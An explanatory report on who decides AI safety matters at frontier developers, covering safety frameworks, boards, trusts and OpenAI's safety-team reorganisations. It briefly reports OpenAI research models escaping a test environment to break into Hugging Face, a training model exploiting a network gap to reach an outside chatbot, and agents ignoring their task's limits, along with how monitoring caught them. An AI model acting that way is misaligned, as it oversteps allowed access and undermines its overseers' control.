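# Who shapes AI safety strategy at frontier AI companies, and how their leaders are judged

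## What does it mean for an executive to be responsible for AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior its makers did not intend. Much of this work happens at frontier developers, a small group of companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust over weeks or months of training on text, code and other data, until the resulting program can write, reason and carry out tasks. Frontier developers also test their models, use them internally, sell access to them and spend much of the revenue on training the next one.

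Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company began as a nonprofit and by October 2026 was heading for a stock-market listing. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude and which he founded with other former OpenAI staff. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, which grew out of his earlier company xAI. Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, which owns Facebook. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, now leads AI at Microsoft. Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose domestic rivals include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

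A chief executive's temperament surely matters, but many of a large company's decisions reach the chief executive as recommendations that somebody else has written. Popular accounts of AI company leaders focus on temperament. For example, *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes a book by the journalist Kevin Roose by describing Amodei as a survivalist, Altman as a seller and Hassabis as a scientist.

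### Where companies settle safety

Starting a training run commits a great deal of computing power for a long time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers analyse the risks before the final run, when the work is least burdensome. Developers still have to decide whether to continue after the run begins, because models learn many of their skills in a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which they are rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier.

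That advice followed a summer of safety problems at OpenAI. In July, the company's research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts by mid-August. Then on 20 September, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, a model in training exploited a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now halts a job automatically if a model reaches the internet. If the software misses something, a person still has to order the cutoff, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

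Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, attracts less notice because there is no public launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treats it as a separate stage between research and public release. 日本時事新聞 explained that the model leaves its isolated environment at this stage and can access the internet, staff messages, source code and the company's infrastructure. OpenAI called this a major change in risk. Before this stage, the company tests whether the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking.

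Releasing a model to the public adds users who try to make it do harm and many more situations for testers to anticipate. A company that sells access to the model can later withdraw that access, but publishing the model's weights for anyone to download is irreversible.

Decisions about money and staffing determine what the safety staff can find and how fast, though they are rarely labeled as safety decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. An executive who approves that spending has less computing power left for training or customers.

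The last decision is what to tell outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and started an internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal advisory group settles disagreements. Without such disclosures, outsiders have little basis for judging the other four decisions.

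### Rules that companies wrote for themselves

Most large developers have published a safety framework for these decisions, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. These frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model at that level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

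The companies wrote these rules because at first nobody else did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed possible practices but left each company to draft its own policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

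California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar requirements. But companies still write their own frameworks. OpenAI, for example, drafted its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet both sets of requirements.

An argument for this arrangement is that the people who build the models know most about how to test them and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can. Its weakness is that a company can rewrite the rules that bind it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A company might revise its framework often because it is learning or because it is loosening its commitments, so readers have to examine each change to tell which.

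### Authority, influence and answerability

A framework usually names someone as responsible. "Responsible" has at least three meanings here, and an executive can be responsible in one sense but not the others.

Authority is the recognised power to decide, and companies assign it differently. According to METR, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, delegates the final word on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist, while at Naver, in South Korea, the board or its risk committee decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

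The people with influence are those whose views prevail in practice. They could include the researcher who picks the tests, an investor, or an engineer the company cannot easily replace. Formal advisers have an official role but may not have much influence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, so under the rules its advice is easy to ignore. However, staff are allowed to ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, so a chief executive who overrules it should expect colleagues to find out. Only the record of actual decisions could show how much influence the group has.

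Answerability concerns who must explain a decision afterwards, and who loses a job, a lawsuit or a reputation over it. It depends on boards, courts and regulators, and can fall on someone other than the person who made the decision. In the European Union, for instance, OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance with the code of practice, and that subsidiary's directors oversee the risks, but OpenAI's chief executive has the power to approve a release.

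### A week before launch

The following case is fictional, and its procedure loosely follows OpenAI's April 2025 framework. A company plans to release a model in seven days. One of the last tests checks whether the model could coach someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. A score of 70% on a set of troubleshooting questions would mean the model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The model scores 66%. An engineer then gives it better search tools, and it scores 73%. A biologist on the team suspects that some of the questions appeared in the training data, which would inflate both scores.

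| Person or body | Formal part | What they do that week |
|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | Writes the report | Puts 66% in the summary and 73% in an appendix |
| Safety advisory group | Recommends | Asks for a three-week trial with real novices |
| Head of product | None | Reminds the chief executive that two large customers have planned around the date |
| Chief executive | Decides | Launches on time, with an extra filter on biology questions |
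| Board's safety committee | Can reverse the decision | Receives a one-page notice the evening before |
| Other staff | May ask for a summary | Mostly hear of the dispute after the launch |
| Regulator and public | Receive a report | Read that the model did not clearly reach the threshold |

The chief executive holds authority throughout. But the head of product's view prevails despite having no place in the procedure, partly because the head of testing chooses which number to put first. The committee has a veto but not enough time to use it. (The strength of OpenAI's equivalent committee is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the company's critics, writes that the board's committee "supposedly" has the power to halt releases.) If a customer later uses the model to make a pathogen, the company might pay a fine, the head of testing might resign, and the chief executive might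 apologise and stay.

A different default could change the outcome without changing who has authority. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was, and it regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under that default, the 73% is enough to trigger the stronger safeguards, and the executive who wants to launch has to make the case, rather than the advisers who want a delay.

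OpenAI faced such a case in the summer of 2026. It judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, ran more tests, and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it. Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework that defines the level in the same period. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model got that far. The rewrite meant that the same leaders were applying the rules while deciding what should replace them.

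### The problem of many hands

Nobody in the fictional company wanted a disaster, and everyone there can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He was writing about government, and later extended the argument to oil companies and banks.

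In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues for continuing to ask about individuals' responsibility, using two tests. The first is whether the person's act or failure to act helped cause the outcome. The second is whether they could have done otherwise, or acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects blaming only individuals because the penalty may fall on people who could not have prevented the harm, or a leader may "take responsibility" and suffer nothing. Thompson also rejects blaming only the organisation, because that makes its members all equally guilty or all equally excused, whatever each of them did.

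For the causal test, Thompson counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in the absence of other acts sufficient to produce the same result. He does this to rule out the common excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse worked for one person, he argues, it would work for each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible.

Competition between AI companies offers a similar excuse. VandeHei portrays Amodei as believing he must get there "before the reckless do". OpenAI's framework even allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. But OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under these conditions, a rival's conduct can justify the change, but OpenAI is still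 accountable for what it does.

Thompson treats pleas of ignorance and compulsion similarly. The fictional chief executive may protest that nobody showed her the 73% figure, but Thompson would still hold her responsible because she should have known that such mistakes were likely, as they are wherever staff have strong reasons to finish quickly. Nor can she say that the market left her no choice. Like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, she had unpleasant options, and it is fair to ask which were realistic. She could have released the model only to a few trusted customers, or held back its biology functions for three weeks.

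Some philosophers think the problem is smaller than it looks. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) object that it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing in principle. Their later work separates a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The launch looks like a case of fragmented responsibility, since the head of testing is responsible for a misleading summary and the chief executive for going ahead without the trial. Thompson's own advice to describe the outcome as exactly as possible supports this view, because a single person is responsible for the decision to skip a trial even if no single person is responsible for an outbreak.

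Thompson concedes that the damage from a large failure can still exceed the sum of everyone's faults. He proposes asking who designed the procedure, or who knew its defects and had the power to fix them, and appointing people to watch for such defects in future. These overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is hard to achieve because people with inside knowledge tend to depend on those they oversee. At OpenAI, the advisory group sees the evidence but is appointed by the leadership, while the board's committee is more independent but relies on the leadership for much of its information. On Thompson's view, a chief executive who appoints the advisers, sets the launch schedule and divides the budget is responsible for how those arrangements work, even when a particular decision never came to her.

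## Who can stop a training run or a release at each company?

At most large developers, the chief executive or someone they appointed can stop a training run or a release. The companies differ more in who has authority over that person. A board of directors can order a halt and dismiss a chief executive who ignores it, so it matters a great deal who elects the board. A nonprofit elects OpenAI's board, while a trust and the seven founders share that power at Anthropic. Founders also hold most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google.

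Written rules can settle who is entitled to refuse a training run or a release, but not whether the refusal would hold. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after staff and investors objected. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalled the episode on the day Anthropic's shares began trading and asked who gets to refuse when commercial pressure conflicts with safety.

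### OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 procedure requires a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. These reviews presumably still follow the April 2025 rules in the Preparedness Framework, which give the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the rewrite under way that summer could assign the decision to someone else.

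Altman was still chief executive in December 2026. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist in May 2024, and Saachi Jain had the title of head of safety in the summer of 2026. Neither post has a vote under the 2025 rules, so Pachocki or Jain could decide a release only if Altman designated one of them to do so. Senior safety staff have a clearer role in drafting rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who can propose changes to the document that OpenAI wrote for regulators. OpenAI reviews that document at least once every 12 months.

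In an emergency, work can be stopped at a much lower level, as with OpenAI's automatic halts for training jobs that reach the internet. Blockport also describes an incident plan in which automated monitoring, an employee or a user can raise the alarm, and a response team then contains the problem. Someone more senior presumably decides whether the work can restart, which is harder because every day of delay costs money. OpenAI says risk assessments may take place at any point in a model's life, including after release, and may draw on post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents.

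At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it became an oversight body without him, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it left the committee with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the for-profit company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can demand extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it.

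Those terms concern releases, and it is less clear that the committee could stop a training run or keep staff from using a model the company never intends to sell. This possible gap in its authority matters more now that OpenAI itself treats internal deployment as a major change in risk.

Overlapping membership is also a problem. When the new structure began, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board, so if the Foundation had overruled the company, its directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions. The best counterargument is that the same terms require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. Kolter can also attend the company's board meetings. He said in November 2025 that his committee could request that a release be delayed, but would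 not say whether it had ever done so.

### Anthropic's executives and board

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its safety framework, dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. From October 2024, the policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and this officer together. Before going ahead with a release, they had to show the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their reasoning, but they did not need either body's consent.

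In the policy's second year, the news site AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had become Responsible Scaling Officer and that Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work. Kaplan was chief science officer on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), but it is less certain that he still held the safety post. If he did, one of the leaders of Anthropic's research was also responsible for deciding when that research had become too dangerous to continue. A senior scientist understands the tests and is hard for colleagues to ignore, but he is hardly an independent check.

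Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a substantially different version on 24 February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and on a roadmap of planned safety work. It also sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. In April, Anthropic expanded the Trust's role in this process. The trustees can now request an outside review of a risk report, they must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. Trustees who suspect that a report is too optimistic can therefore request a check, but this does not let them veto the model.

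The board can overrule the executives. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October, before the company went public. There were seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, which had filled three of them:

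- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former White House official
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis

Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth seat in May, and five months later the trustees had not replaced him. During those months the Trust had chosen only three of the six directors, although it had the right to a majority. Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so the Trust's three directors could not outvote the other three if he sided against them.

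Since the stock-market listing in November, the founders normally control the minority of board seats, while the Trust keeps the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board has a safety and risk committee, which in late October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust, rather than the founders, fills both of their seats. Hastings was lead independent director, and Daniela Amodei chaired the board.

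Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can choose most of the board. Anthropic has that status because of the Trust's power over the board. The Trust, which Anthropic designed to restrain its executives, therefore also allows one of them to serve on this committee.

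### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this was not enough because the law lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit but gives the public no recourse if they don't. The Trust is meant to hold directors accountable through trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can remove the directors they elect.

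Its legal instrument is a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before trading began, the share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. It carries no right to profits and no vote on other matters that go to shareholders generally. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the share has no expiry date.

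Anthropic's trustees could not themselves stop a launch that Dario Amodei had approved. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the company's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could then order Amodei to wait, or dismiss him. But recruiting directors takes time, as the vacancy since May shows, and a launch may be only days away. The Trust is therefore much better placed to change who runs Anthropic than to stop a particular model's release.

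The Trust may also have some more direct powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported four days before the first filing that the Trust could block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. In the post, loops found a narrower right in the company's charter, which required Anthropic to tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring most of the company's shares. Advance notice would give the trustees a chance to act through their directors. At that time neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops argued that the company's stated purpose was a reason to publish both.

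Trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, and Anthropic takes part in the choice as a consultant. Lichtenberg listed four trustees in late October 2026, with a fifth seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June
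- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

Anthropic's filing describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A defender could answer that the trustees' main task is to judge directors, which people who have run large institutions are good at. They can also get technical advice from the outside reviewers they approve. But someone still has to recognise when a reassuring risk report deserves a second look, and that is harder for a trustee without a technical background in AI.

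### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic intended the trustees to be open to challenge. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The designers called this third option a failsafe and set the required majority to rise over time as the technology became more powerful.

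By October 2026 the company's own leaders had more control over the failsafe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. The founders hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October, Anthropic planned to create the Class E shares once the offering was complete. The November amendment moved this to just before completion and otherwise kept the main terms.

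The founders can keep this control with a comparatively small stake in the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Issuing more shares cannot dilute their 50.1% of the vote, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all of their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the vote and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Amazon and Google, both large investors, mainly hold non-voting shares. Google therefore has a financial interest in a rival but little formal say in how that rival handles safety.

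Dario Amodei needs a majority of the seven founders to use the founders' share. The other six are Daniela Amodei, Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the public shareholders' vote. Outside investors could decide a contested question only in that situation, which a split among the founders over safety could plausibly cause.

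This failsafe has some advantages over the one from 2023. Investors might have voted to remove trustees who caused an expensive delay, whereas the founders and staff joined a company with a stated safety mission and know what its models can do. But each founder's shares were worth around $17 billion to $19 billion at the price range in the November filing, and many employees also own stock. The founders are also now half of the coalition that can overrule the Trust, which exists partly to restrain them.

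This balance lasts only until the company that holds the Class F share has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The share then disappears, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL reports that the board will split at that point into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Staggering slows a hostile takeover, because a buyer cannot replace every director at once. The filing also covers the possibility that someone outside the Trust acquires the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

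### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 to become the division's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its day-to-day operations. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

The change may have affected safety decisions less than one would expect from the titles, because Google's Frontier Safety Framework had not given Hassabis the final word. Under the February 2025 version, when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, staff wrote a response plan, and "appropriate" corporate bodies reviewed and approved it. The framework's examples of such bodies were an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council within Google DeepMind, and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google. A plan could pause release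 or further development until better safeguards were ready. In September 2025 Google extended its reviews beyond public launches to some large internal deployments.

This leaves it unclear whose approval is required. Because the framework listed the councils as examples, the company could choose which of them reviewed a given model. A council whose members report to Kavukcuoglu would also find it harder to refuse him than one that answers to Pichai. Hassabis chairs a division, which does not give him the legal powers of a company chair, so his ability to stop a release probably depends on how far Pichai and Kavukcuoglu defer to him. They may defer a great deal, given his reputation and his post at Alphabet.

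Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu as his superior, and Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold shares with ten votes each and together control a majority of the votes in board elections. Alphabet has no body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to limit their control over who sits on the board.

### Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team without naming its members. After seeing the test results, the team can approve a release, or ask for more testing or stronger safeguards first. A model that reaches the "high" risk level should stay inside the company, and Meta should stop developing one that reaches the "critical" level. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds most of the shareholder votes. The directors could advise him to stop a training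 run, but if they insisted, he could replace them at the next election.

Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a high-risk model. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include reasons why the safeguards are adequate and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework does not specifically name Mustafa Suleyman's post. Microsoft's shares carry one vote each and no founder controls them, so it is the only American company discussed here where ordinary shareholders could vote out the board over a safety decision or a costly delay.

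SpaceXAI's arrangements are the least clear. In a risk management framework published in August 2025, its predecessor xAI said it intended to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, and listed shutting a system down among the possible responses to an imminent catastrophe. It did not specify who would order the shutdown, or who could overrule Elon Musk if he refused. Like Zuckerberg, Musk has shares with extra votes, and in practice the power to stop a run very likely rests with him.

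### Chinese developers

METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025, and none of the companies was Chinese. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not make that promise, although both signed a set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 that included testing models for serious risks. The commitments do not identify who at each company makes the final decision to stop a training run or a release.

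Liang Wenfeng held most of DeepSeek through affiliated firms as of early 2025, so probably no one inside the company could have overruled him on a training run or release. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of directors. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's Trust, but the partners are insiders who own stock, and Alibaba did not design it for AI safety.

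The Chinese state has a more definite power over releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of shaping public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can withhold registration. The rules exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in China. Officials can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, but these rules give them no way to stop the training run that produced it.

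### Formal powers compared

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive (Altman) or a designee, under the April 2025 rules | Safety and Security Committee, for releases; the company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Authors of the risk reports, with comments from outside reviewers | Chief executive (Dario Amodei) and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the rules in force until February 2026 | The board; the Trust, by replacing directors; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
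| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the response plan | One or more internal councils, under the February 2025 rules | Pichai; Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can outvote |
| Meta | Staff who assess the risks | A leadership team, under the February 2025 rules | Zuckerberg, as chief executive and holder of most votes |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates, under the February 2025 rules | The board, which ordinary shareholders elect |
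| SpaceXAI | "Risk owners", if appointed | Not specified in the August 2025 framework; probably Musk | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Unclear | Unclear; at DeepSeek probably Liang | Chinese authorities, for many public services |

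## How have leaders reorganised safety work?

Safety frameworks rarely specify how many people run the tests, whom they report to, or how many chips and how much time they get. Executives decide these things as part of ordinary management and can change them without amending a published rule. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because it has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff and several of those who left have publicly explained why.

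### Teams, reporting lines, chips and deadlines

A dedicated team makes someone responsible for a problem, and that person can hire for it, ask for a budget and complain when other groups get in the way. If an executive breaks up the team, its members may keep running the same tests in other groups, and the company would then still comply with any rule that requires those tests. But their new managers set their priorities, and a manager with a product to ship may want them to work on something else.

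Reporting lines affect which objections reach the top. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can ask for a delay directly. If she reports to the head of research instead, she must first persuade someone whose own schedule would suffer and who has a large say in her pay. But she is also closer to the training runs, where problems are easier to fix than in a finished model.

Safety researchers also need computing power. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, for example, they have to train the model and then question it thousands of times. An executive can stall that work by turning down requests for chips, and outsiders would rarely hear about it. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, because it often requires one AI system to check what another is doing.

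Deadlines determine which tests are feasible. A month-long trial with human volunteers is realistic for a company that releases a model twice a year, but if it releases one every six weeks, its testers will probably have to settle for an automated test. An executive can give testers more time by delaying a release or pausing a training run.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. About six people who knew the team's work told the business magazine Fortune (2024) that the company never kept this promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever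 and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike explained his resignation publicly, and The Verge quoted him in its headline, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

If Fortune's sources are right, the leadership had weakened the team well before dissolving it. For most of that year, outsiders would have seen a large public commitment and two well-known leaders, but not the refused requests.

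Safety staff continued to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought those who left had given up individually. His count is an estimate by a critic who had left four months earlier. It may omit people who did similar work under a different title after the reorganisation, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall of nearly half.

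Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), part of his group's work passed to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

Joshua Achiam had become head of Mission Alignment a month earlier. Altman asked him to work across the company to keep its projects and culture in line with its mission. Gizmodo describes his team as an apparent successor to Superalignment, but the two teams did different jobs. OpenAI probably lost less technical research when it dissolved Mission Alignment in February 2026 than when it dissolved Superalignment. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

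In late March 2026, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. According to SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026), safety moved to Mark Chen and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. SiliconSnark is a satirical newsletter and got Chen's title wrong (he is chief research officer), but its account fits the fact that Chen announced the next change to the safety teams. Altman could still decide on a release himself, but probably with less direct contact with the people who had tested the model.

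### The merger of safety and research

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that he was leaving after a reorganisation that combined the safety and research teams. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, so there are two managers between Jain and Altman.

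In his memo, Chen linked the change to OpenAI's pace. He wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which increased the demands on safety staff. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

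OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face that same weekend, but the company's leaders did not yet know, so the break-in did not prompt the merger. The merger determined who would manage the response.

Heidecke was one of several experienced safety leaders who left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and in 2025 chaired the Safety Advisory Group. Outside safety, OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's top deputy within about a month. One person familiar with the changes described them to Axios as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. A company preparing for a stock-market listing might replace many executives for reasons unrelated to safety, but OpenAI still has fewer people who remember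 why it made its earlier safety decisions.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed that the company had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called this streamlining before its listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

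An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson also said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial.

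Both accounts describe senior specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain oversees all three specialists and can compare what they find. Whether she has people working full-time on that comparison matters more than the team's name. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled at hacking and also willing to ignore the limits of their task, so a specialist in only one of those problems could have underestimated the danger.

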